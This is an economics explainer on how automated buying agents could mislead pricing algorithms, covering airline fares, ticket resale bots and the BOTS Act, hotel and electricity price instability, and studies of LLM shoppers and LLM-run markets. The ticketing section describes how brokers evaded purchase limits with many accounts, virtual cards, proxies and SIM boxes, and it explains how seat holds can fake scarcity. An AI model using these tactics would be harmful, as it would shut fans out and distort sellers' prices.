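Suppose a system does forecast from searches and has learned a rate of one booking per 10,000. For a flight with 100,000 searches, it forecasts ten bookings. If agents double the searches without adding any travellers, it forecasts 20 and raises the fare. When only ten come in, or fewer because of the higher fare, it adjusts its rate to one booking per 20,000 searches and lowers the fare again. The error would return whenever the agents' share of searches jumped, and it would last longest on routes with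 few bookings to learn from.

The error could just as well go the other way. A system that counts each search as a customer who saw the fare and turned it down would treat the searches as evidence that the fare is too high, and cut it. So even where software sets prices based on searches, more searching by agents doesn't necessarily make flights more expensive.

### How little it takes to move a learned price

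Bookings are a much more direct way to mislead such software. In the 2022 academic model, the number of people who book at a fare f is

d(f) = ν e^(−φ(f/f₀ − 1))

where ν is the number who would book at a reference fare f₀, and φ measures how sensitive they are to price. With seats to spare, revenue is highest at a fare of f₀/φ.

The recommended price doesn't depend on the number of travellers, ν. If agents kept a tenth of all customers away at every fare, the software would record fewer bookings and recommend the same price. To lower the price, agents have to stay away when the fare is high and buy when it is low, which is what a price trigger does.

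Suppose that 1,000 people would book at a reference fare of $100 and that φ is 0.5, so the best fare is $200. The airline tries $200 on some flights and $250 on others, and sells 606 tickets at $200 and 472 at $250. If 20 of the 472 buyers have agents that wait for a $200 flight instead, the airline sells 626 tickets at $200 and 452 at $250. It then estimates φ at 0.65 and concludes that the best fare is about $154.

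A shift by 4% of the buyers at the higher fare has cut the price for everyone by 23%, from $200 to $154. The airline may not notice, because revenue changes little with price near its peak. It earns only about 3% less at $154 than at $200, a loss that could easily look like an ordinary bad month.

The airline can protect itself by testing prices that are further apart. If it had compared $100 with $300, the same 20 people would have moved its estimate only to $186. But such tests cost more, because the airline earns less at either fare than at $200. The model's records also drop the oldest flights as new ones come in, so the mistake fades if the agents stop waiting.

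### Refusing a good price on purpose

All of this can happen by accident. But a buyer who knows the seller is learning has a reason to turn down a good offer, because refusing it may lower later prices.

Suppose a restaurant's agent orders a case of olive oil every week from a wholesaler whose software sets a price for that restaurant alone. The case is worth $100 to the restaurant, and the wholesaler charges $80. If the agent refuses once and the software permanently drops the price to $50, the restaurant gives up $20 of consumer surplus that week and saves $30 every week after that.

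Whether that pays depends on patience. Let δ be the weight that the restaurant gives to next week's surplus relative to this week's. Refusing pays if

δ × (100 − 50) > 100 − 80

or whenever δ is above 0.4, which is true of almost any business.

The wholesaler can defend itself by lowering the price more slowly. If a refusal gets the restaurant only $2 off, refusing is worthwhile only when δ is above 20/22, or about 0.91. A restaurant with a δ of 0.9 buys at $80, while one with a δ of 0.95 refuses for nine weeks, until the price is down to $62. If the restaurant cares about next week as much as this one, any price cut makes refusing worthwhile.

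In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) measured a seller's regret, the revenue it loses compared with selling to a buyer who never refuses strategically. They proved that if the buyer values goods now more than goods in the far future, the seller can use a pricing algorithm whose regret per sale shrinks towards zero as sales add up. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee this against a perfectly patient buyer.

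Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) later strengthened the guarantee in *Optimal Regret Minimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. Their algorithm penalizes a refusal by offering the same price several more times before cutting it. In the olive oil example, if the wholesaler repeats $80 for nine weeks, even a drop to $50 is not worth the wait for a restaurant with a δ of 0.9. The algorithm's total regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sales, whereas the earlier algorithm's regret grew at least as fast as the square root.

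These results assume a single buyer who deals with the seller repeatedly and goes without the product after refusing a price. But a buying agent can often find a substitute. If another wholesaler sells the same oil for $85, a refusal costs the restaurant only $5 a week. Refusing for the sake of a $2 cut is then profitable once δ is above about 0.71, so the slow price cuts that previously kept the restaurant from bluffing no longer do. Comparison shopping, which is useful to a buyer anyway, also makes bluffing cheaper.

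Most consumers would gain nothing by bluffing, for the same reason that a single agent has little incentive to turn down the cheaper of two airlines. A company that ran many customers' agents, however, could gain. In the example of the airline testing fares of $200 and $250, 20 travellers were enough to change the price, though they would have to give up a flight they wanted, or take a later one, so that others could pay less.

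The seller would also need to recognize returning buyers. An algorithm that punishes refusals only works if the buyer can't come back under another name, and software can easily do that on a site that doesn't require an account. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (2022) studies a seller that faces many patient buyers rather than one, which is closer to an ordinary shop's situation.

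### Drivers who switched off together

The best evidence that people coordinate to mislead a pricing algorithm comes from the supply side. Ride-hailing apps raise fares when there are more passengers than drivers nearby, and drivers can create a shortage by switching off their apps. In 2019, reporters found drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington logging off together shortly before flights landed, waiting for the fare to rise, and logging back on.

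Suppose 30 drivers are waiting for 30 passengers, and the normal fare is $25. If all the drivers stay online, they earn a total of $750. If they all log off until the fare rises to $40, perhaps 24 passengers still want a ride, and the drivers earn $960. Six drivers get no passenger, so the group gains but some members lose unless they take turns. A driver who stays online while the rest are off gets a high fare without taking that risk. If too many do so, the fare never rises, so the drivers need some trust or a way to monitor each other.

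In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues used game theory to work out when drivers gain from acting together like this. They then separated slow price changes from quick ones in ride-hailing data from 137 locations around the world, and at some locations found patterns that match the shortages their theory predicts. They had no record of which drivers were online, so the evidence for any one location is indirect. Together with the reports from Washington, it makes a convincing case that the practice is real.

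The drivers needed only a shared car park and a way to agree on when to act. Buying agents could do the reverse, holding back demand until a price drops, and agents run by the same company wouldn't need to meet or trust each other. But a company might not instruct its agents to do this, since competition authorities might treat it as a buyers' cartel.

### Seats that nobody has paid for

Software can also make a seller's remaining stock look smaller than it is. When someone starts to book a seat, most airlines and ticket sites take it off sale for a few minutes so that the customer can pay. A program can keep the seat off sale without spending anything by repeatedly starting a booking and letting the time run out. Resellers have a reason to do this if they want to find a customer before they commit their own money, and a rival might do it to make a flight look full.

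The pricing software may then react to a shortage that doesn't exist. If it counts held seats as sold, it raises the fare for everyone else, and some of them book elsewhere. When the holds expire, the seats come back with less time left to sell them, and the software may have to cut the fare.

Agents could cause a milder version by accident. An agent that needs permission to pay may start a booking to hold the seat, then ask its owner. If 40 agents an hour do this for a flight, and each holds a seat for 15 minutes while it waits, ten seats are off sale at any given moment. A flight with ten seats left would look sold out even if few owners said yes.

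Sellers can shorten the holding time, ask for card details before holding a seat, or give a held seat less weight than a sold one when they set the fare. The first two make booking harder for people as well. The third requires an estimate of how many holds turn into sales, and that estimate is also based on past customers, most of whom did their own booking.

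## What did automated buying do to ticket markets?

Tickets for a popular concert are usually cheapest when they first go on sale, so buyers gain by being first, whereas an airline passenger with a good agent can gain by waiting for the fare to drop. In the late 2000s, programmers began writing software to buy tickets before other people could, and ticket sellers have been trying to block it ever since.

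Bots probably had little effect on the price a scarce seat finally sells for, because that depends on how many people want to go and what they will pay. They had more effect on who gets the seat at its original price and how much money people waste trying to get it at that price.

### Why cheap tickets start a race

Suppose a band sells 10,000 tickets at $100, and 10,000 people would still want one at $300. Each ticket is worth $200 more than it costs, or $2 million in total. A broker, who buys tickets to resell them, can collect that difference. As long as some of the $2 million is left after expenses, another broker has a reason to join in, so brokers as a group will spend up to about $2 million to get tickets. This spending, which economists call rent-seeking, creates no additional seats.

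The band could avoid all this by charging $300. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, write that underpricing has long puzzled economists because it costs performers revenue and lets brokers profit. Some artists underprice deliberately. Pearl Jam tried to set firm limits on ticket prices and fees in 1994. Taylor Swift refused demand-based prices for the Eras Tour, accepting a lower income for the sake of a long career, according to a press report cited in Greene (2026), *The Price Is Never Right*. Such artists are in effect giving each fan $200, but it is hard to make sure that fans receive it.

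### Speed first, then accounts

Ticket bots continuously check ticket sites for new releases, reserve what they find and show it to a human operator, according to a 2016 Senate report quoted in Key Investment Group's *Complaint* (2025), a court filing by a Maryland ticket broker. They buy under as many names, addresses and card numbers as they need, and they defeat the tests that sites use to tell people from programs. Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* describes another advantage, which is that a bot that reaches the front of the queue checks out much faster than a person can.

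In 2016, New York's attorney general published an investigation of the state's ticket industry. One broker's bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute, despite a limit of four per customer. Brokers' markups averaged 49%. Bots were only part of the reason fans couldn't get tickets. For the most popular concerts, on average, more than half of the tickets went to industry insiders and presales, such as those for holders of certain credit cards, before the general sale opened.

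Greene cites Queue-it, a company that runs online waiting rooms for ticket sites, which found that bots make up about 40% of ticketing traffic in general and 60% to 90% for popular sales. Queue-it sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in high figures. Traffic is also a poor guide to purchases, because one bot may load a page thousands of times without buying anything.

A waiting room that admits people in random order removes the advantage of speed, but it still favors anyone who holds many accounts. Suppose the band's site works this way and lets each admitted account buy four tickets. If 20,000 fans join with one account each, the first 2,500 accounts admitted get all the tickets. Each of those places is worth 4 × $200 = $800 to a broker, so with N accounts in the room, an account is worth $2,000,000/N on average. Brokers keep adding accounts until that value falls to what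 an account costs them.

| Cost of one more account | Accounts in the room | Fans' share of the tickets | Brokers' spending on accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200,000 | 10% | $1.8 million |
| $50 | 40,000 | 50% | $1 million |
| $100 | 20,000 | 100% | nothing |

Cheap accounts shut fans out without making brokers as a group any richer, because brokers spend their gains competing with each other. At $100 an account, competition from fans alone is enough to make entry unprofitable for brokers. Real brokers differ in skill and cost, so the better ones keep some profit.

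### What the brokers made

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key in August 2025, alleging that in just over a year it bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The $7 million difference is only a rough guide to profit because it excludes any revenue from the remaining tickets and Key's other expenses.

The FTC also describes how Key got past Ticketmaster's checks.

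| What Ticketmaster checked | What Key allegedly used |
|---|---|
| Account | Thousands of accounts, some fictitious and some that it bought from other people |
| Credit card | Thousands of card numbers, many of them virtual |
| Internet address | Proxy or faked addresses |
| Code sent to a phone | "SIM boxes", devices that receive messages for many phone numbers |

Two other brokers have faced similar allegations since. The FTC said that Elite Events and Tickets used analytics software to track artists' popularity and bought more than 100,000 tickets, making over $3.5 million (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October 2026, the government sued REPS & Co. of San Diego, which allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million, or about nine cents for each dollar spent. REPS reportedly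 kept an internal guide, the "Error Bible", to Ticketmaster's obstacles (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*).

Both companies allegedly relied on people to do the buying. Elite recruited hundreds of buyers, many in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines, with ads offering $400 to $600 a week. REPS also hired buyers in the Philippines, according to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026). A broker with enough accounts apparently doesn't need a bot, as the waiting-room example also suggests.

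Brokers make far more on some shows than on others. The figures below are all government allegations. The Swift figures come from Bruce Houghton of the music trade site Hypebot, the Springsteen figures from Meadowlands Media, a New Jersey publisher, and the other two from Giacomazzo.

| Concerts | Broker | Tickets | Profit | Profit per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, 38 shows, 2023 | Key | 2,280 | $1,217,010 | $534 |
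| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | REPS | 7,624 | $833,323 | $109 |
| Pitbull, Syracuse, 2024 | REPS | 5,430 | about $120,000 | $22 |
| Bruce Springsteen, New Jersey, 2023 | Key | 1,530 | $20,901 | $14 |

Springsteen's 2023 tour sold some seats at prices that followed demand, and fans complained loudly. Swift reportedly refused to price seats this way, though an earlier report that Greene cites claimed the opposite. The same broker made almost forty times as much per ticket on Swift as on Springsteen. That fits the idea that demand-based prices reduce brokers' profits, but a comparison of two artists is weak evidence, since Swift's crowd may have been much larger relative to the number of seats.

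### Does resale do any good?

Resale moves seats from people who value them less to people who value them more. For example, a fan who falls ill can sell to one who missed the sale. Brokers sometimes lose money. At a Senate hearing in 2016, Senator Jerry Moran cited an estimate by the resale site StubHub that half of the tickets sold there went for less than face value.

Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, weighed these gains against the effort buyers put into getting tickets first. They matched Ticketmaster's sales for several hundred rock concerts in the summer of 2004 with resales on eBay and StubHub, then fitted a model in which fans and brokers anticipate the resale price when deciding whether to buy at the first sale. The resale they observed increased the total value that concertgoers got from the seats by 5% on average, but the extra effort to get cheap tickets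 and the transaction costs offset a third of this gain.

If the seats at a concert were worth $1 million to their holders without resale, resale would add $50,000, of which about $17,000 would be wasted. So resale produced a small net gain overall. The estimate counts a dollar for a broker the same as a dollar for a fan, and it is based on concerts from 2004, before most ticket bots existed. The use of thousands of accounts and hundreds of hired buyers may well have raised the wasted share since then.

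### What sellers tried

Purchase limits were the simplest response, and the FTC's cases show how they fail. Key allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. That is fewer than six per account, so Ticketmaster would not have caught it by enforcing the limit on each account.

Identity checks raise the cost of each extra account, which helps fans in the waiting-room example. A phone code costs a broker with a SIM box very little. A passport or driving licence check would cost far more, but it also slows genuine fans and may shut out people without the right documents.

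Demand-based prices remove the gap between face value and resale price. If the band in the example charged $300, brokers would have no resale profit to race for, and the $2 million would go to the band and its promoter. A fan who would have paid a broker $300 is no worse off, but one who would have got a $100 ticket has to pay $200 more or go without a seat.

Greene distinguishes true dynamic pricing from tiered pricing, which fans also call "dynamic". In tiered pricing, the organiser decides beforehand how many tickets to sell at each price, and the displayed price jumps when a tier sells out. With 4,000 tickets at $100 and 6,000 at $300, brokers race only for the first tier, and the gap shrinks from $2 million to $800,000.

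Oasis fans complained of dynamic pricing in 2024 when the price of some tickets doubled, but after a year's investigation Britain's competition authority found that Ticketmaster had used price tiers. For a Paul McCartney tour, standard tickets that started at £30.95 rose to as much as £592. Andrew Parsons, who runs Ticketmaster in the UK, told Members of Parliament that people, not a computer, had set those prices in advance. If no algorithm sets prices, buying agents' purchases can't mislead one and can only use up the cheap tier sooner.

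Greene argues that demand-based pricing has left fans as badly off as scalping did. The average ticket price for the world's top 100 tours rose 43%, from $92.42 in 2019 to $132.62 in 2025. General inflation explains part of the increase, and the figures don't isolate the effect of pricing methods.

Ticketmaster ran auctions that sold the best seats to the highest bidders. Bhave and Budish compared the auction prices with eBay prices for similar tickets and found that, on average, the auctions eliminated the profit a broker could have made by buying and reselling. Even so, auctions have not become the usual way to sell concert tickets. They don't suit artists who want ordinary fans, rather than the highest bidders, in the front rows.

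A lottery keeps the price low and removes the advantage of speed, but extra accounts still improve a buyer's odds unless the organiser can tell who is behind each entry. Organisers can also restrict resale. Ticketmaster offers a feature that lets fans resell only at face value, so brokers can't profit unless buyers and sellers arrange a side payment.

For the 2026 World Cup, FIFA combined several of these methods. More than 4.5 million people entered the first draw for the right to buy. When sales began in autumn 2025, prices ranged from $60 for some group matches to $6,730 for the best seats at the final, which rose to $8,680 by December. FIFA also ran its own resale site and charged the buyer and the seller 15% each, or $90 in total on a $300 resale. After supporters protested, it set aside a small number of $60 seats at every match for national associations to give to their most loyal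 fans. Most of the gap thus went to FIFA, while a few fans got a large discount that buyers could not obtain by being faster or using extra accounts.

### The BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in December 2016. The law bans bypassing the technological controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queue order. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them knew or should have known how they were obtained. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

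The FTC used it against three brokers in 2021 and then not again until 2025. The three faced $31 million in penalties but paid $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more. Similarly, under its July 2026 settlement, Elite owes $10.8 million but will pay only $300,000 unless it is found to have lied about its finances. The $300,000 is less than a tenth of what Elite allegedly made, so the fine alone would hardly deter other brokers.

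In March 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the act rigorously. Key sued the agency that July, and the agency sued Key a month later. Key says that it has never used bots, that the whole legitimate resale trade works through multiple accounts, and that Ticketmaster does not enforce its limits against Key. An economic analysis commissioned by Key found that it had kept to posted limits in about 98% of cases. Applying the limit to each account separately could reconcile that finding with some of the FTC's figures. It would not explain the Springsteen concert, where Key allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of 5.5 per account when the limit was four.

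In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the FTC's case against Key Investment Group, rejecting the argument that brokers are immune if they don't use bots. He did not decide whether Key broke the law. A day earlier, he had let Key's constitutional challenge go ahead, and on 11 May the FTC asked him to reconsider that decision, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

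The FTC and seven states have also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, which they accuse of helping brokers evade the limits. Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Make Splash in Ticket Resale Market* (2025) sets out the allegations. One executive allegedly wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". In 2021, the companies allegedly decided against third-party identity checks because these were "too effective". Ticketmaster also gave brokers software that gathers tickets from many accounts in one place for resale. According to PPC Land's *FTC sues ticket brokers who bought 2,280 Taylor Swift tickets illegally*, a 2018 internal presentation showed that Key controlled more than 3,100 fake accounts.

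Ticketmaster earns fees on both the first sale and any resale on its site. If the fee were 20% each time, a $100 ticket sold directly to a fan would bring in $20, and one that a broker resold for $300 would bring in $80. The company says it has spent more on stopping scalpers than the rest of the industry combined. It argues that the FTC's reading of the law would apply to anyone with more than one account (Bloomberg, *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots*, 2025). In September 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit, so Ticketmaster must hand over internal records (Houghton, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, 2026).

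### A fan's agent in the same queue

A personal agent has one owner, one account and usually one or two seats to buy, so it can't buy up a concert's tickets. If the fans in the waiting-room example all sent agents, each fan would have the same chance as before. Brokers would still get more tickets by using more accounts.

Suppose 40,000 people each send an agent to a first-come, first-served sale of 10,000 tickets. All the agents would arrive in the first second, and tiny differences in network speed would decide who gets a seat. If each ticket is worth $200 more than its price, a one in four chance of getting one is worth $50 on average. A guaranteed place at the front would be worth up to $150 more, and a company running agents could charge for it. Much of the discount the band meant for fans would then go to the agent companies, as it once went to brokers. A lottery, or a random delay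 added to each request, would make the extra speed worthless.

Automated buying can also overload the seller's site. Godoy reports in *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* that billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's site during the 2022 Eras Tour sale, and that the company cancelled the sale to the general public. AI agents that keep reloading the page would add to that traffic even if each one were buying only one ticket.

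An agent could be better than its owner at walking away from a high price. A person who has queued for hours and then sees a price twice as high as expected may pay it because they have already waited so long, while an agent with a $150 limit would leave if the price exceeded it.

The difference between a fan's agent and a broker's bot is what the software does with the ticket. An agent that can see the resale price might suggest entering every popular sale, whether or not its owner wants to go, and selling whatever it wins. Thousands of people doing this would have the same effect as a broker with thousands of accounts, and identity checks wouldn't catch them because every account would belong to a real person. Brokers already know how to recruit people to open accounts; Key, for example, allegedly used friends, family and paid strangers. Face-value resale rules would work better than identity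 checks because they remove the profit from reselling.

Sellers would also struggle to tell consumers' agents from scalpers' bots. Ticketmaster looks for many purchases from the same internet address, and thousands of agents running on one company's servers might share a few addresses and behave almost identically. It is also unclear how the BOTS Act applies to these agents. An agent that buys one ticket within the limit seems to be outside the act's main target. But the act also protects controls that keep the queue in order, so using an agent that solves a test meant to exclude software might break the law even if it buys only one seat.

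## When do many agents following one price make a market unstable?

Ticket agents would all arrive in the same second because a sale opens at a fixed time. A price drop can have the same effect. If thousands of agents watch one hotel rate and book when it drops, they all book at once. This is synchronised demand, in which many buyers act at the same moment because they follow the same signal in the same way. It makes a market unstable only when the seller reacts to it too strongly, given how buyers will respond to the next price.

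### A seller that corrects too much

Suppose a hotel chain has 10,000 rooms to fill each night and charges one price for all of them. At $100, exactly 10,000 people want a room. Each morning the chain's pricing algorithm compares last night's demand, including people turned away, with the 10,000 rooms. It raises the price by k dollars for each room it was short, or cuts it by k dollars for each empty room. Demand rises by b rooms for every dollar the price falls, so b measures buyers' price responsiveness.

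If the price is $10 too high, 10b rooms stay empty and the algorithm cuts the price by 10kb dollars. In general,

next error = (1 − kb) × current error

The product kb is the share of the error that the seller corrects each night. At 1, the seller corrects the whole error in one night. Between 1 and 2, the price overshoots, but each error is smaller than the last, so the price still settles. Above 2, each error is larger than the last. The price therefore settles only if kb is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.01 and a starting price of $110, the price moves as follows:

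| Night | b = 50 | b = 150 | b = 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.00 | $110.00 | $110.00 |
| 2 | $105.00 | $95.00 | $88.00 |
| 3 | $102.50 | $102.50 | $114.40 |
| 4 | $101.25 | $98.75 | $82.72 |
| 5 | $100.63 | $100.63 | $120.74 |
| 6 | $100.31 | $99.69 | $75.12 |

Every step in the last column looks sensible on its own. On night 2, 12,640 people want a room at $88, so the algorithm raises the price. On night 3, 3,168 rooms stand empty at $114.40, so it cuts the price. Because demand can't fall below zero, the swings eventually stop growing, and the price ends up bouncing between about $45 and $165. This chain has no rivals and counts its demand correctly, so the swings are neither a price-war cycle, which needs rival sellers, nor the spiral-down effect, which needs a seller that misreads its customers.

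The price can also keep moving in one direction. If buyers take fewer rooms when the price falls, because they expect it to fall further, b is negative. With b at −20, a price $10 too low is $12 too low the next night and $14.40 too low the night after. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated stock-market crash the size of the one in 2010. With no attacker involved, 400 AI traders that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Shoppers' agents can't sell off hotel rooms the way traders sell off shares, but they can all stop booking.

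### Why agents raise the response

An agent can detect a one-night hotel price cut that most people would miss, compare it with other hotels and perhaps move the trip. But agents aren't especially sensitive to price unless their owners want them to be. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave AI shoppers a mock shop page with eight products and randomly varied the prices, ratings and positions. When the instructions asked only for something that would suit a typical person, a 1% price cut raised a product's sales by 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model, about the same response as human shoppers show.

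The researchers then told the agents to ignore position and put price first. The response to a 1% price cut rose to about 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.2% for GPT-4.1. For the hotel chain, 1% of the price is $1 and 1% of the guests is 100 people, so b would be about 560 to 920 for these agents.

A minority of guests using agents would be enough to destabilize the chain. If other guests have a b of 50, as in the first column, b reaches 200 and kb reaches 2 once 17% of guests use GPT-4.1 agents with that instruction, or 29% with Claude Sonnet 4. This assumes that rival hotels' prices stay fixed, as the prices of the other seven products in the experiment did on average. If all hotels cut their prices together, agents would have less reason to switch. Agents now place far fewer than 1% of online orders, so most sellers are probably a long way from this threshold.

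### Late data and shared triggers

Delayed booking data lowers the threshold for instability. Suppose the chain's booking report arrives a night late, so that each price change responds to the night before last. When b is 150, the price settles without the delay, but with it, two nights at $110 are followed by prices of $95, $80, $87.50, $117.50 and $136.25. The algorithm cuts the price from $95 to $80 because it is still reacting to the empty rooms at $110. With a one-night delay, the price settles only if kb is below 1. The limit is about 0.62 with a two-night delay and about 0.45 with a three-night delay, at which point the price doesn't settle even when b is 50.

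Price triggers cause a different problem, because they make demand jump at a single price. Suppose that 9,000 ordinary guests want a room at $100, plus 50 more for each dollar off. Another 3,000 travellers have agents that book at $95 or less. Demand is then at most 9,250 rooms above $95 and at least 12,250 at $95 or below, so no price brings it to exactly 10,000. Starting from $100, the algorithm's price soon repeats a three-night cycle of about $89, $114 and $97.

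Agents could end up with the same trigger because people like round numbers, because an assistant suggests "5% below the usual price" to everyone, or because many agents use the same fare forecast.

### Household devices and electricity prices

Electricity is the closest real case, because car chargers, water heaters and batteries can already respond to prices automatically. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market where households pay the wholesale price, which in most US regions changes every five minutes. The grid operator knows the cost of generating power but not how much households will want at a given price. So it predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the previous one, and sets the price at the cost of the last unit needed to meet that demand.

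The price settles if consumers respond to it less strongly than producers do. Suppose producers supply 100 megawatts more for each extra dollar, and consumers use 60 megawatts less. If the price is $10 too high, consumers use 600 megawatts too little. The operator sets the next price to match that low demand, which makes it $6 too low, and the price after that is $3.60 too high. If smart devices raise the consumers' response to 120 megawatts, a $10 error grows to $12, then $14.40. The hotel chain's errors are the same at a b of 220, which is also the sum of the producers' and consumers' responses here, in megawatts per dollar.

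Demand that doesn't respond to price makes a market more stable. In a simulated day where only 7.5% of the original fixed demand stayed fixed, the market fluctuated 51 times as much as it did without real-time prices. With 70% still fixed, it fluctuated 2.3 times as much. The two simulations also used different cost and demand curves, so the fixed share doesn't explain the whole gap, but other runs that varied only this share also showed smaller fluctuations when more demand was fixed. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that real-time prices for a small part of the population would do little harm.

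Better demand forecasts helped only a little. When the operator predicted demand from several past intervals instead of one, it could stabilize an unstable market from any starting point only if consumers' response was barely stronger than producers'. Limiting how fast consumers can change their electricity use works better because it reduces their response. The model leaves out congested power lines and sudden losses of wind or sun. Roozbehani and colleagues note that when supply is erratic, responsive demand may be worth having despite the extra volatility.

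Some tariffs avoid the feedback by fixing the cheap hours in advance, but then the start of the cheap period triggers many devices at once. If 100,000 cars that charge at 7 kilowatts all start at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts in a second, creating a new peak in the quiet hours. To prevent this in Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds by default. Chargers must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum has to be adjustable remotely. The rules cover chargers sold for private use at homes and workplaces, according to the government's guide for sellers, *Regulations*.

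The reason, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *United Kingdom* summary, is that chargers switching on or off simultaneously "could cause significant grid instability". The same regulations make simultaneous switching more likely by requiring chargers to avoid weekday peak hours (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m.) by default. Without a delay, many cars plugged in after work might start charging together at 10 p.m.

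With the ten-minute delay, the 100,000 cars add about 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. With the full thirty minutes, they would add about 23. But all the cars still end up charging at once, so the delay slows the jump without lowering the new peak. Chargers that shift their charging at the request of a network or supplier are exempt from the delay, according to the charger maker myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*. The exemption is probably sensible, since whoever sends the requests can stagger them. The rule is a precaution and doesn't show how large the jumps would have been without it.

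### How alike are AI buyers?

The British rule assumes identical devices will behave identically. Shopping agents are less uniform than chargers, but those that run on the same model have a lot in common.

Allouah and colleagues showed each model the same eight products 1,000 times, shuffling their positions. In some categories the choices were heavily concentrated on a few products, and two of the eight stapler brands were never picked. The most-picked products also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. After Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, a Fitbit and a Kenmore product each lost about 25 percentage points of their share, although the products themselves had not changed. The most-picked desk lamp and toilet paper changed too.

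Suppose 4,000 of the hotel chain's guests use agents that run on one model, and an update to the model shifts their choices by 25 percentage points. The chain gains or loses 1,000 guests overnight. If b is 50, the price that fills the rooms moves by $20. This is a shock rather than instability, because kb hasn't changed and the price will settle at its new level within a week or so. It would still be unpleasant for a small hotel, and an algorithm that attributes the drop to a change in what travellers want will be wrong.

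Real agents vary more than this, partly because shoppers use different assistants. The models favour different positions on a page: GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. They also differ in how often they miss small discounts. When Allouah and colleagues marked down one of eight identical listings by 1%, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. Agents also vary because their owners give them different instructions. Allouah and colleagues deliberately gave none about taste, but adding one about price greatly changed the agents' choices.

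These tests measure what agents buy, but synchronised demand depends on when they buy. Agents with different tastes in hotels would still buy at the same time if they all relied on the same prediction that prices will fall on Tuesday.

### Markets run by language models

Simulations can show whether language models calm a market with feedback in it or make it worse. The cleanest test comes from del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast determines what the price turns out to be. In one version a high forecast produces a low price, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much:

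price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount

The price balances at 60. If all six forecast the last price, each error returns with the opposite sign and about 95% of its size, so it takes about 60 rounds to shrink by 95%. For the hotel chain, that would be a kb of 1.95, just inside the stable range. Human participants settled within about ten rounds. GPT-4 agents took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 agents took about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they shrank. All of them settled faster than they would have by repeating the last price.

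The agents' memory mattered a lot. Each agent always saw the full price history, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers, with the reasoning, it also saw. When GPT-4 saw only its latest answer, it never settled.

In the other version, high forecasts produce high prices. Buyers create this kind of feedback when they wait for a lower price, because their waiting pushes the price down. In this version, GPT-4 settled quickly at a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long bubbles. One bubble burst because a single agent forecast a lower price even though it had written that the price would rise. The error was probably random, and it helped only because the other agents hadn't made the same one. The language models' strategies varied less than the human participants' did, so in a larger market there would be fewer such errors to stop a trend.

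The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2024, but newer work hasn't removed the concern. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post offers, and a trade happens when the two meet. Human traders reliably find the price that balances supply and demand in such markets. The language models didn't get as close to that price, and results differed substantially between model families.

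Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found a more dramatic failure in *Agent Bazaar*, where five firms run by language models sold one product for 365 simulated days. Simple programmed buyers each looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest, and the firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. When buyers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. The average price in those markets was around three and a half times the cost, because a lone survivor could charge what it liked. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices stayed steady at just under twice the cost.

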